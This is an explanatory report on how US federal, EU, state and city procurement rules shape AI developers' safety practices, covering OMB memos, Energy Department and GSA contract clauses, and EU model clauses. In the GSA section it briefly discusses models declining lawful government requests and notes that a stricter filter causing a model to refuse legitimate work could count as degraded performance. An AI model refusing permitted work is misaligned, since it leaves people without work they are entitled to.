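# How public procurement rules affect AI developers' safety practices

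## What procurement rules and voluntary commitments are

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public bodies. *AI in public procurement*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts this spending at about 13% of GDP across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. A public procurement rule is a requirement that the government buyer must apply, or the supplier must meet, in such a purchase. Some rules, such as a delivery deadline, serve the purchase itself, while others use it to pursue a wider aim, such as lower pollution or better working conditions.

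Governments now buy artificial intelligence, in particular access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some buyers attach conditions about how a model behaves, what its developer discloses, or what happens when something goes wrong. The developer is the company that trains the model, which may not be the company that sells it to the government. Many developers have also made voluntary public promises about safety. Both the conditions and the promises relate to safety practices, meaning what a developer does to find, reduce, disclose or respond to harm from its models.

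The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), a toolkit for public buyers, makes a common argument for using purchases this way. It argues that government buying often strongly influences markets, especially young ones, and can set a baseline while an industry is still debating its own standards. This is a reason to expect an effect on AI developers, but it doesn't measure that effect.

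### The stages of a purchase

US federal purchasing is a good example of the procurement sequence, and many of the largest AI developers sell to the federal government. An agency first works out what it needs. *Contracting Process*, a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), divides the process into six phases. Officials handle the first two, planning and initiation, inside the agency, apart from some market research with vendors. The agency then publishes a solicitation, which states what it wants to buy, how companies can bid, how it will compare offers and the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023), agencies post solicitations for planned contracts above $25,000 on a public website, with a few exceptions.

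Companies that want to compete must register with the government. Officials evaluate the offers against the criteria in the solicitation. Before award, the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, must find the winner "responsible", meaning fit to hold a public contract. Usually one company wins, but under supply schedules the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, signs standing contracts with many vendors, and other agencies order from those vendors.

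The company then delivers the work, the agency pays its invoices, and an official checks the work against the contract. At the CDC, that official cannot make material changes to the terms, because only the contracting officer can approve a change or an extension. Many contracts also contain options, which let the government extend the contract for a further period on terms agreed at the start. A contract ends when the work is complete, when the government lets an option lapse, or when the government terminates it early. Termination because the contractor failed to meet the terms is called termination for default.

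### Four places for a safety requirement

A buyer that cares about safety can make it a condition of eligibility, a scoring criterion, a contract clause or a condition of renewal. Each option affects different companies at a different moment. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House memo on how federal agencies should buy LLMs, touches on all four. Its subject is truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which overlap only partly with safety.

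Eligibility rules determine which companies may win a contract. They concern the company more than its offer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* makes this distinction. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US federal purchasing, already requires officers to consider a company's integrity, its past performance and, "as appropriate", its safety programmes for the goods or services it would supply. It is unclear whether an officer could interpret safety programmes broadly enough to include testing a language model.

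European law is stricter about what a buyer may ask of bidders. *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires buyers to exclude companies convicted of offences such as fraud or corruption, and allows them to exclude a company for grave professional misconduct. Buyers may otherwise set conditions only on professional suitability, finances and technical ability, and every condition must be proportionate to the subject of the contract, so a town buying translation software would struggle to demand that bidders have a company-wide policy on biological weapons.

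A scoring criterion leaves the door open and gives points instead. European buyers must normally publish the weight of each criterion in advance, and they may score the process of production even where it leaves no trace in the finished product. On that wording a buyer could plausibly give points for how a developer tested its model. The weakness is that a low price can buy back the lost points. Take an invented competition with weights of 60% for price, 30% for capability and 10% for safety:

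| | Price (60%) | Capability (30%) | Safety (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 80 | 80 | 100 | 82 |
| Bidder B | 95 | 80 | 20 | 83 |

A bidder can win with a fifth of the safety marks. To limit competition on price alone, the European Commission proposed a single procurement law in September 2026. It would give quality criteria at least 30% of the score unless the buyer explains why not, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Safety would share that 30% with other quality criteria. In the US, the White House memo allows but does not require agencies to use a vendor's disclosures to compare offers, provided the solicitation includes a suitable criterion.

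A contract clause is the most direct of the four, though it binds only the winner and only while the contract runs. The Office of Management and Budget relied most heavily on contract clauses, ordering agencies to include terms on compliance with its two principles in every new solicitation for an LLM. It also advised agencies to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment. The label's stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem, so despite the word "eligibility" it does not amount to a bar on bidding.

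The same memo told agencies to add the new terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.207 Exercise of options* gives agencies some leverage, since an officer must first determine that the contractor's performance has been acceptable, that it has no active exclusion record and that the extension is the government's most advantageous choice. But the officer should also consider the need for continuity and the cost of disruption, so a threat not to renew is weak when an agency has built its daily work around one model.

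European buyers have less room to add a safety term after awarding a contract. Under the European Union directive, a new condition that might have attracted other bidders or led to a different winner can count as a substantial change and require a new competition. The rule exempts low-value changes and changes that the original documents clearly provided for. A careful buyer would therefore allow for later safety terms in the first solicitation.

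### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer makes publicly, alone or with others, without a contract or law that binds it. Joint pledges to governments are the most visible kind. The British and South Korean governments secured one at a summit in Seoul from 16 companies, including firms from the US, China and the United Arab Emirates, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the law firm Freshfields' summary, each company promised to publish a safety framework, state in it the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

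So the joint pledge called for a further kind of commitment, the company safety framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, describes levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm, and the protections the company intends to apply when a model reaches them. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it.

Codes of practice are closer to law than other voluntary commitments are. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, only just fits the definition of a voluntary commitment. Independent experts drafted it with input from developers and others, and developers can choose whether to sign it. But the duties it covers are compulsory under the EU's AI Act, and the code gives signatories a way to show that they comply.

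### How the two instruments differ, and where they mix

| | Requirement in a public contract | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the text | The buyer, within procurement law | The developer, alone or in talks with governments and other developers |
| Who is covered | The company that signs the contract, and others only if its terms reach them | Any developer that joins or publishes, whether or not it sells to governments |
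| What binds | Contract law, while the contract runs | Reputation and the developer's own governance |
| What follows a breach | A demand for correction, loss of payment, termination, a worse record in later competitions | Public criticism and political pressure |

Procurement contracts seem weakest in coverage, because their requirements cannot apply to a developer that never sells to a government, directly or through another company. Free models raise a similar problem, since the Office of Management and Budget did not require agencies to apply its memo to LLMs that they obtain under a free, open-source licence. A voluntary commitment can cover all of these developers if they want to join.

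A procurement contract appears to offer stronger remedies for breach than a voluntary commitment, at least on paper. Besides facing termination, a European company can be excluded from new competitions for up to three years if its serious failures on an earlier public contract led to early termination or damages. However, the European Union directive guarantees buyers a right to terminate in only three situations: an unlawful substantial change to the contract, a contractor that the buyer should have excluded at the outset, and a serious infringement of EU law in the award. To terminate over a broken safety promise alone, the buyer needs a right to do so in the contract or in national law.

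Procurement rules and voluntary commitments can overlap. A buyer can turn a voluntary text into a contractual one, and the World Economic Forum advised governments to write relevant codes of practice into their requests for proposals. The White House memo similarly requires agencies to request the acceptable use policy, which the developer typically drafts, and the model, system or data cards, which summarize how a model works, what risks its developer found and how it scored in tests. The developer decides most of what goes into these documents.

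In ordinary commercial practice, the seller can also end up drafting the contract. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, distinguishes off-the-shelf purchases from customised ones. Buyers can write their own requirements into the contract for a customised system, but for an off-the-shelf product they start from the vendor's standard licence and look for gaps between it and their needs. A subscription to an existing chatbot resembles an off-the-shelf purchase, so the "buyer sets the text" entry in the table often overstates the buyer's control.

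Companies also make some promises to stay eligible for contracts. In European procurement, a company that faces exclusion for misconduct may show that it has become reliable again. To do so, it must prove that it has paid or undertaken to pay compensation, cooperated with investigators, and taken concrete technical, organisational and personnel measures to prevent further misconduct. These measures could look voluntary to an outsider, even though the purchasing rule would be a large part of the reason for them.

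### Five kinds of safety practice

"Safety practice" is too broad to measure as one thing. A developer might publish longer documents and test less. It helps to sort the practices into five kinds:

- Documentation covers what the developer writes down and hands over, such as model cards and acceptable use policies.
- Testing covers attempts to find harmful behaviour, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.
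- Safeguards in the model cover whatever shapes or blocks its outputs: training, standing instructions to the model, content filters.
- Security covers protection of the model and of customers' data against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.
- Incident reporting covers what the developer tells customers or authorities after something has gone wrong, and how fast.

Purchasing rules can cover each kind. The White House memo makes documentation the minimum and lets agencies ask for more, including bias test results and the types of output that safety filters restrict. The June 2026 draft of the GSA clause, a federal contract clause on LLMs, addressed security by restricting access to government data and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts.

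The kinds also differ in how likely a change made for one customer is to reach others. A developer that writes a better model card for one agency can give it to every customer at almost no cost. Safeguards are easier to confine to a single customer. The Office of Management and Budget listed customisable instructions, which a customer adds to the base model's own, among the controls that agencies may ask about. A developer could use such settings to satisfy a government buyer without changing the model that everyone else uses.

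### The causal question

Compliance with a procurement requirement is fairly easy to observe, but it is a poor guide to whether the requirement changed a developer's practice. For example, if an agency requires a model card, a developer that already gives the same card to all its customers can comply without changing anything.

The question that matters is what a developer did that it would not have done without the purchasing rule. What it would have done without the rule, all else being equal, is the counterfactual. As a subtraction:

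*effect of the rule = practice with the rule − practice without the rule*

When a developer is subject to a procurement rule, observers can see its safety practices under the rule but not what they would have been without it. Anyone who claims the rule had an effect has to estimate the latter, allowing for the developer's other reasons to act, such as private customers, competitors, new laws and its own earlier promises. The effect can differ across the five kinds of practice, and it can be negative if a buyer's terms lead a developer to remove a safeguard it would otherwise have kept.

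Timing makes a procurement rule's effect harder to estimate. A developer may have planned to start a test next year and bring it forward to win a contract, in which case the rule added only one year of testing. It is also possible to underestimate the effect. If a developer was about to drop an expensive test but kept it because a contract required it, someone who compares its practice before and after the rule will see no change and wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

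## From a White House memo to a contract clause in the United States

The main US purchasing rule for language models began as a rule about political bias. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for LLMs that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

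The order instructs agencies, so it binds a company only once an agency has written the order's principles into a contract. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the neutrality principle appeared in a White House memo, a departmental contract clause and three versions of a government-wide clause. Its wording became stricter in some of these texts and looser in others.

### The memos

The Office of Management and Budget already had a general memo on buying AI when Trump signed the order. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, dates from April 2025 and replaced guidance from the previous administration. Several of its ideas appear later in the GSA clause, though the memo isn't mainly about bias. They include a preference for American systems, protection against dependence on one vendor, and updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features.

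In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued M-26-04, the memo on unbiased AI, to implement the executive order. At a minimum, agencies must request from a vendor an acceptable use policy, model, system or data cards, resources for users such as tutorials and developer guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for these reports.

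An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use calls for it. The longer list covers:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the standing instructions that tell the model how to handle incomplete or contested information
- the types of output that filters block, and any red teaming for bias
- training or development outside the US, and changes made to comply with another government's regulations
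- the vendor's bias test results and methods, and its benchmark scores for accuracy, honesty and helpfulness
- controls and evaluation tools for the customer, and features that make the model cite its sources
- changes that a seller other than the developer has made to the model's outputs.

The Office of Management and Budget requires an agency to obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but it sets no pass mark, such as a minimum score on a bias test. In its memo, the office also discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, how much the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

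The memo excludes national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For existing contracts, the practical deadline is the next option to extend, so the new terms reach different contracts at different times. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

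### How the Energy Department turned disclosure into testing

The Energy Department issued its acquisition letter on May 8, 2026, about eight weeks after the deadline. The letter gives contracting officers a ready-made clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", and instructions for using it. It has no expiry date, so it could outlast the memo it implements.

Before any company bids, the department office that wants an AI system must complete an impact assessment covering matters such as privacy, cybersecurity, bias testing and human oversight. Before the department awards a contract for a high-impact system, such as one whose output is a principal basis for decisions about health or access to essential services, it also needs legal review, cybersecurity approval and written agreement from its chief AI officer. In the solicitation, the department should ask bidders for a plan to test for bias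 and include scoring criteria on responsible AI and the ability to reduce risk.

The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the White House memo, under which an agency may ask to see bias test results. The clause requires the contractor to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, update the tests periodically and give the government summary results on request. Where feasible, the tests include prompt pairs, which are matched questions on a political topic that let a tester compare how the model treats each side. The contractor must also check every year that the system still complies, unless the government sets another interval. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost, if necessary by adjusting the model.

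The department's requirements also cover more than bias. The memo's item on red teaming concerns only biased outputs, whereas the Energy Department can ask for information about any red teaming or adversarial testing before deployment. It can also ask for the safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to safety policies or content-moderation settings if the changes are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of outputs the government uses.

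If a contractor breaks these terms, the government can give written notice and set a deadline for fixing the breach. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause makes compliance a material condition of payment, which can also affect liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

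The clause will probably achieve less than its wording suggests, for two reasons. First, it requires the contractor to "design" the system in line with the principles, which a reseller can't do for a model that another company trained. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors at every tier, but that only helps if the developer accepts it. Second, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department excluded them because it considers the policy difficult to apply to research, and it has promised further guidance. For now, the clause probably doesn't cover some of the department's most technically expert users of AI.

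### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's contracts matter more for the whole market because many agencies order from them. GSA sent its first draft clause to vendors on March 6, 2026, as part of "Refresh 31" of its Multiple Award Schedule. A refresh updates the Schedule's standard terms, and a mass modification then applies the changes to existing contracts.

Vendors initially had two weeks to comment. After complaints, GSA moved the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause to a later refresh. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* quotes a procurement lawyer, Kelsey Hayes, who had never seen anything so substantive go through a Schedule modification. In its notice on the draft, GSA (2026) promised to consider relevant comments but not to publish a formal response to them.

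GSA's draft, then titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), it banned AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" government use, which is similar to the wording of the policy at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

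GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 and took comments until early August. It issued the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its acquisition regulation for a whole class of contracts. A deviation lets an agency use new terms before it completes formal rulemaking. Under the memo that carries it, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use a new text immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, here October 19. They can also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor should get something in return. The text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

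The memo is a slightly odd vehicle, since its main purpose is to cut procurement regulation. GSA doesn't plan to publish marked-up changes between versions and suggests that readers use AI tools to compare them. Law firms and reporters have done most of the comparing so far.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM will process government data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
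| Licence to use | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the LLM; the contractor keeps the underlying model |
| Refusals by the model | No refusals based on the company's discretionary policies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neutrality or factuality | Unbiased AI Principles | Model must be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Reasonable efforts towards factual accuracy and objectivity |
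| Notices | Incidents within 72 hours; some notice of changes | Incidents within 72 hours; 30-day and seven-day notices of changes | Incidents within 72 hours; 30 days before a material change; seven days for weaker guardrails |
| Flow-down | Not mandatory, but the contractor answers for its AI providers | Mandatory, according to four supply-chain roles | To subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
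| Open models | Non-US components banned | Ban removed | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models; no such exception for models that publish only their weights |
| Liability after termination for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The biggest change from the June draft was the clause's narrower scope. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the draft might have covered a contractor whose own systems handled government data only incidentally. The final clause automatically exempts cases where the contractor uses an LLM only for internal work that the government does not buy or access, or where the LLM is incidental to a commercial product. A consultancy that summarises its own meeting notes with a chatbot should therefore be exempt, unless the contracting officer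 specifies otherwise.

GSA ended up with much weaker neutrality requirements than the Energy Department. The June draft expressly prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that this language is gone and that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

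That is a much softer duty, but GSA kept considerable power over the result. The government can run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. So a contractor could make every reasonable effort and still lose the work because of a test it had never seen. Agencies' choice of tests may influence developers more than the factuality duty does.

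The softer wording also leaves a gap between GSA's terms and the White House's requirements. M-26-04 still requires agencies to put terms on both Unbiased AI Principles into every new LLM solicitation or order. A factuality duty plausibly covers truth-seeking, but whether it covers ideological neutrality is unclear. Agencies that order through GSA may have to add their own neutrality terms, and developers could then face different wording from different agencies.

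### Does the ban on refusals survive?

The March draft would have barred a contractor from refusing to produce outputs or perform analyses because of the company's discretionary policies. Of the draft's terms, this one arguably would have affected safeguards most directly. Developers train models to decline some requests, and their usage policies forbid some legal uses. The draft could have put a contractor in breach when a model declined a lawful government request.

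It is unclear whether any form of the ban remains. Will's account of the final clause does not mention it, nor do Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and the detailed summary in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Because these are all summaries, the omission is only weak evidence that GSA dropped the ban.

Another provision could have some of the same effect. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final clause takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements. If a developer's usage policy forbids a type of surveillance that the clause permits, the agency could argue that the policy doesn't bind it. But this precedence affects only what the agency may ask the model to do. If the developer has trained the model to decline, the agency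 would need some other term to demand a version that complies.

### The seven-day notice of weaker guardrails

The provision closest to safety, in the ordinary sense of preventing harm, is a duty to report. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of the outputs. Ordinary material changes, such as adding or replacing an LLM, require 30 days' advance notice, according to Legal 500. When a provider retires a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of the provider's notice.

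In a hypothetical case, a developer loosens its filter on hacking questions for all customers on June 1. If the seven days run from the change, the contractor has until June 8 to tell its GSA contracting officer. The Energy Department's clause would require notice before June 1 if the change was reasonably likely to affect the safety of outputs the government uses.

Under either clause, a developer can weaken its guardrails and still comply fully if the contractor reports the change. The government's remedy is to stop using the model, which could be a serious threat to a developer with large federal sales but is a minor one to a developer with few.

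The wording also requires both the change and its effect to be material, so a developer that relaxes its filters in ten small steps might never have to report them. But the reporting duty could cover some safety improvements. A stricter filter doesn't reduce guardrails, but if it makes the model decline legitimate work, an agency could reasonably say that performance has degraded.

Perhaps the biggest practical effect would be on testing. A contractor can only report a weakening that somebody has noticed, and noticing it reliably means running the same safety tests before and after each update. Developers that already do this would only have to pass on the results. Others might start testing, or might equally decide that not knowing is safer. The effect depends largely on whether the developer is obliged to give the contractor this information. Legal 500 points out that a company integrating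 someone else's model may rely on the provider to tell it about system changes, security incidents and changes made for foreign governments.

The 72-hour incident report covers a different subject from the seven-day notice. Contractors must report incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, then send daily updates until they resolve the incident. Those three criteria come from information security, so the 72-hour duty would probably not apply if a user tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions without affecting government data.

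### What industry comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and the final text matches many of the requests, several of them closely. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the final text includes changes industry groups had asked for, and a GSA spokesperson credited stakeholder feedback. GSA did not formally answer the March comments, so it is harder to tell which comment led to which change, and some revisions may have come from inside government.

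Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The June draft passed obligations down to other companies based on their role, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this would cover developers and operators with no part in the main contract. The final clause covers a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) had objected to "processed by" as the trigger for the whole clause, and GSA replaced it with the narrower test. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a definition to protect records of AI use that reveal how the government works, and the final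 clause includes a similar one.

Earlier objections had already changed the June draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, a cap on decommissioning liability, and a chance for contractors to correct problems before termination for cause. The final cap is 25% of the order's value, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs on a $2 million order.

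Industry did not get everything it asked for. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, requested a phased timetable, but GSA allowed three weeks between the issue date and the effective date. The clause also still overrides contractors' commercial terms when they conflict, which had been a major industry complaint since March.

The result for open models is mixed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that open-source AI might be excluded. PSC had also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. GSA exempted only fully open models and open-source components from flow-down of the foreign-control terms. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes the architecture,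 code and datasets as well as the weights. The data test may still help a developer that releases only weights, because if it never handles government data, it should fall outside the definition of a subcontractor.

The comments made the clause easier for vendors to accept, mostly by narrowing its scope and softening its neutrality and data terms. The duty to report weaker guardrails seems to have changed less. The law firm Alston & Bird described 30-day and seven-day change notices in the June draft, and the final clause has notices with the same two periods. Reactions in October were relieved but not enthusiastic. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) found that some earlier commenters still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

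Many vendors will become subject to the clause only when GSA updates the Schedule. According to Wiley's alert, GSA plans to add it in Refresh 34 on November 6, 2026. GSA had not issued that refresh by the end of October, and it had already postponed the clause once. Until the refresh, the clause applies to an existing Schedule contract only if a contracting officer adds it.

### What is new for a developer

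Developers were already writing much of what these texts ask for, such as use policies and model cards. The Office of Management and Budget noted that vendors rarely produce model, system and data cards together, and worded its request so that one type would be enough. A developer that already has a published policy, a model card, a user guide and a support inbox can probably complete the paperwork for the minimum list in an afternoon.

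| Requirement | Source | What it probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy, model card, user guides, feedback channel | White House memo | Little for a developer that already publishes them |
| Results of the vendor's own bias tests | White House memo, on request | Disclosure, but no new test |
| Regular bias tests and a yearly compliance check | Energy Department | New tests, or a fixed schedule for existing ones |
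| Notice of weaker guardrails | GSA clause | A new report, and possibly tests before and after updates |
| Summary of the steps a system records while it works | GSA clause | A product feature, if the system lacks one |
| Disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | GSA clause | A new record for developers that sell in several countries |
| Security incident reports within 72 hours | GSA clause | Little where the vendor already sends similar federal reports |

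How much new work the last row requires depends on the vendor. A cloud service with authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, already reports incidents to the government. GSA now accepts those reports if they contain substantially the same information and the vendor sends them to the contracting officer at the same time. A vendor new to federal work would have to build a reporting process from scratch.

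The contractor must provide a summary of steps when a system reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent before it answers. The summary must be available through the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface. According to MeriTalk, the clause requires a summary of what the system recorded, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. Such a summary is easier to provide than an explanation but less informative, because a log of the documents a model opened does not show why it relied on one of them over the others.

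The new demands therefore mostly concern bias tests, notices and records. Neither the White House memo nor the Energy Department's clause requires a developer to test whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The Energy Department can ask what adversarial testing a developer has done, but a developer that has not tested for these risks could say so and still comply. GSA reserved the right to assess models for safety itself, so the government would choose and run those tests.

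## What European, state and city buyers ask for

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) starts from risk, whereas US federal terms for language models concentrate on bias, notices and records. The clauses are ready-made terms that a public buyer can attach to its contract with an AI supplier. "High-risk" is a category in the EU's AI Act that includes, for example, software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit.

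The template is based on standard conditions that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) turned them into a European draft and took much of its content from the AI Act, which EU lawmakers were still negotiating. The current version came out on March 5, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

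Buyers of AI that isn't high-risk can use a lighter version, which the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes as customisable to specific needs. This version still covers risk management and data governance, according to *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

The templates are voluntary, and any public organisation that buys AI from an outside supplier may use them. Naves suggested that buyers could apply the high-risk version to simple rule-based software if its effect on people justified the effort. The Commission calls its text a working document and leaves full responsibility with the buyer. The buyer also needs a main contract, because Naves left out matters such as payment, delivery times and liability.

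### Three duties in the high-risk template

Buyers first ask for risk management. Suppose a town buys a system that ranks applications for social housing. Before delivery, the supplier must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, for example that the system ranks disabled applicants too low. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker treating a low rank as a sign of fraud. The supplier then removes or reduces each risk through design as far as technically feasible, adds controls for the risks that remain, and gives the town the information it needs. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the town's own environment if the town asks. This work continues throughout the contract.

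The template's weak point is that the supplier decides when the remaining risk is low enough. The 2023 draft required the supplier to judge the risk "reasonably" acceptable, but the 2025 version omits that word. The buyer can partly make up for this in an annex where the parties write down the required levels of accuracy. A European buyer can therefore set a pass mark in the contract, which the White House memo on unbiased AI doesn't set.

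The second duty, technical documentation, asks for much more than a typical model card. The supplier must hand over enough for the buyer or a third party to assess whether the system complies. The list includes:

- the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system optimises for
- the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and how the supplier cleaned and labelled it
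- the computing resources used to develop, train and test the system
- test logs, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- any pre-trained model from another company, how the supplier used or changed it, and the licence terms.

The last item matters most for language models. A supplier that builds a housing tool on a rented model can describe how it uses the model, but it can provide the original training details only if the model's developer shares them. The template's separate article on data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets, which will usually be false when the supplier rents an LLM.

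The third duty is human oversight. The supplier must build the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, for example with a stop button. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. In the housing example, the supplier could meet most of this duty with good screen design and some training for caseworkers, so the developer of the underlying model might not have to change anything.

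### Contract duties before the legal ones

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. A buyer that uses the template doesn't have to wait, because the supplier's duties under the contract apply from the dates set there. If the town signs in January 2027 for delivery in April, the supplier needs a working risk management system by April, at least seven months before the Act's earliest new deadline.

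No regulator enforces the contractual version. Under the template, the supplier checks its own compliance before delivery, and the buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year or after a substantial modification. The auditor can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises, and the buyer can publish the conclusions. These rights are strong for a buyer with the money and expertise to use them. The buyer pays for the auditor and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a failure.

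A supplier that expects the Act to cover its product in December 2027 would probably have written most of these documents anyway, so the contract mainly makes it write them sooner. The contract could have a larger effect where a buyer uses the template for software outside the high-risk category, because the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to such software.

It is unclear how often buyers use the templates, and publishing a template doesn't show that anyone has signed a contract containing it. Sanchez-Graells criticised the 2025 update as very minor in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, and found the commentary of little help to buyers who need to fit the clauses into a full contract. These weaknesses could plausibly keep use low. However, Wall wrote in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses were quickly becoming a source of best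 practice for private AI contracts. That would be a case of spillover from public procurement, but it is a practising lawyer's impression and would need a count of contracts to support it.

### The GovAI Coalition

American cities and states have pooled their efforts through the GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in November 2023 so that public agencies could share policies, questions for vendors and contract terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that it had more than 150 member agencies in March 2024, and by August 2025 the coalition claimed over 850. San José is now turning it into a nonprofit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation, according to ArcaMax.

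The coalition's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about what a system does, what data its makers trained it on, how well it performs and how the vendor manages it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of the completed forms. Its standard contract clauses cover what vendors must do after winning a contract. Their topics include performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response, monitoring and audits, according to a GovAI Coalition presentation. The presentation describes the aim as giving agencies "more teeth" on AI than their existing privacy and security terms provide.

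The FactSheet is one of the few disclosure tools in this field that researchers have evaluated using vendors' actual answers. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed sheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored the sheets from one to three with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The team also interviewed 19 people at vendors and public agencies.

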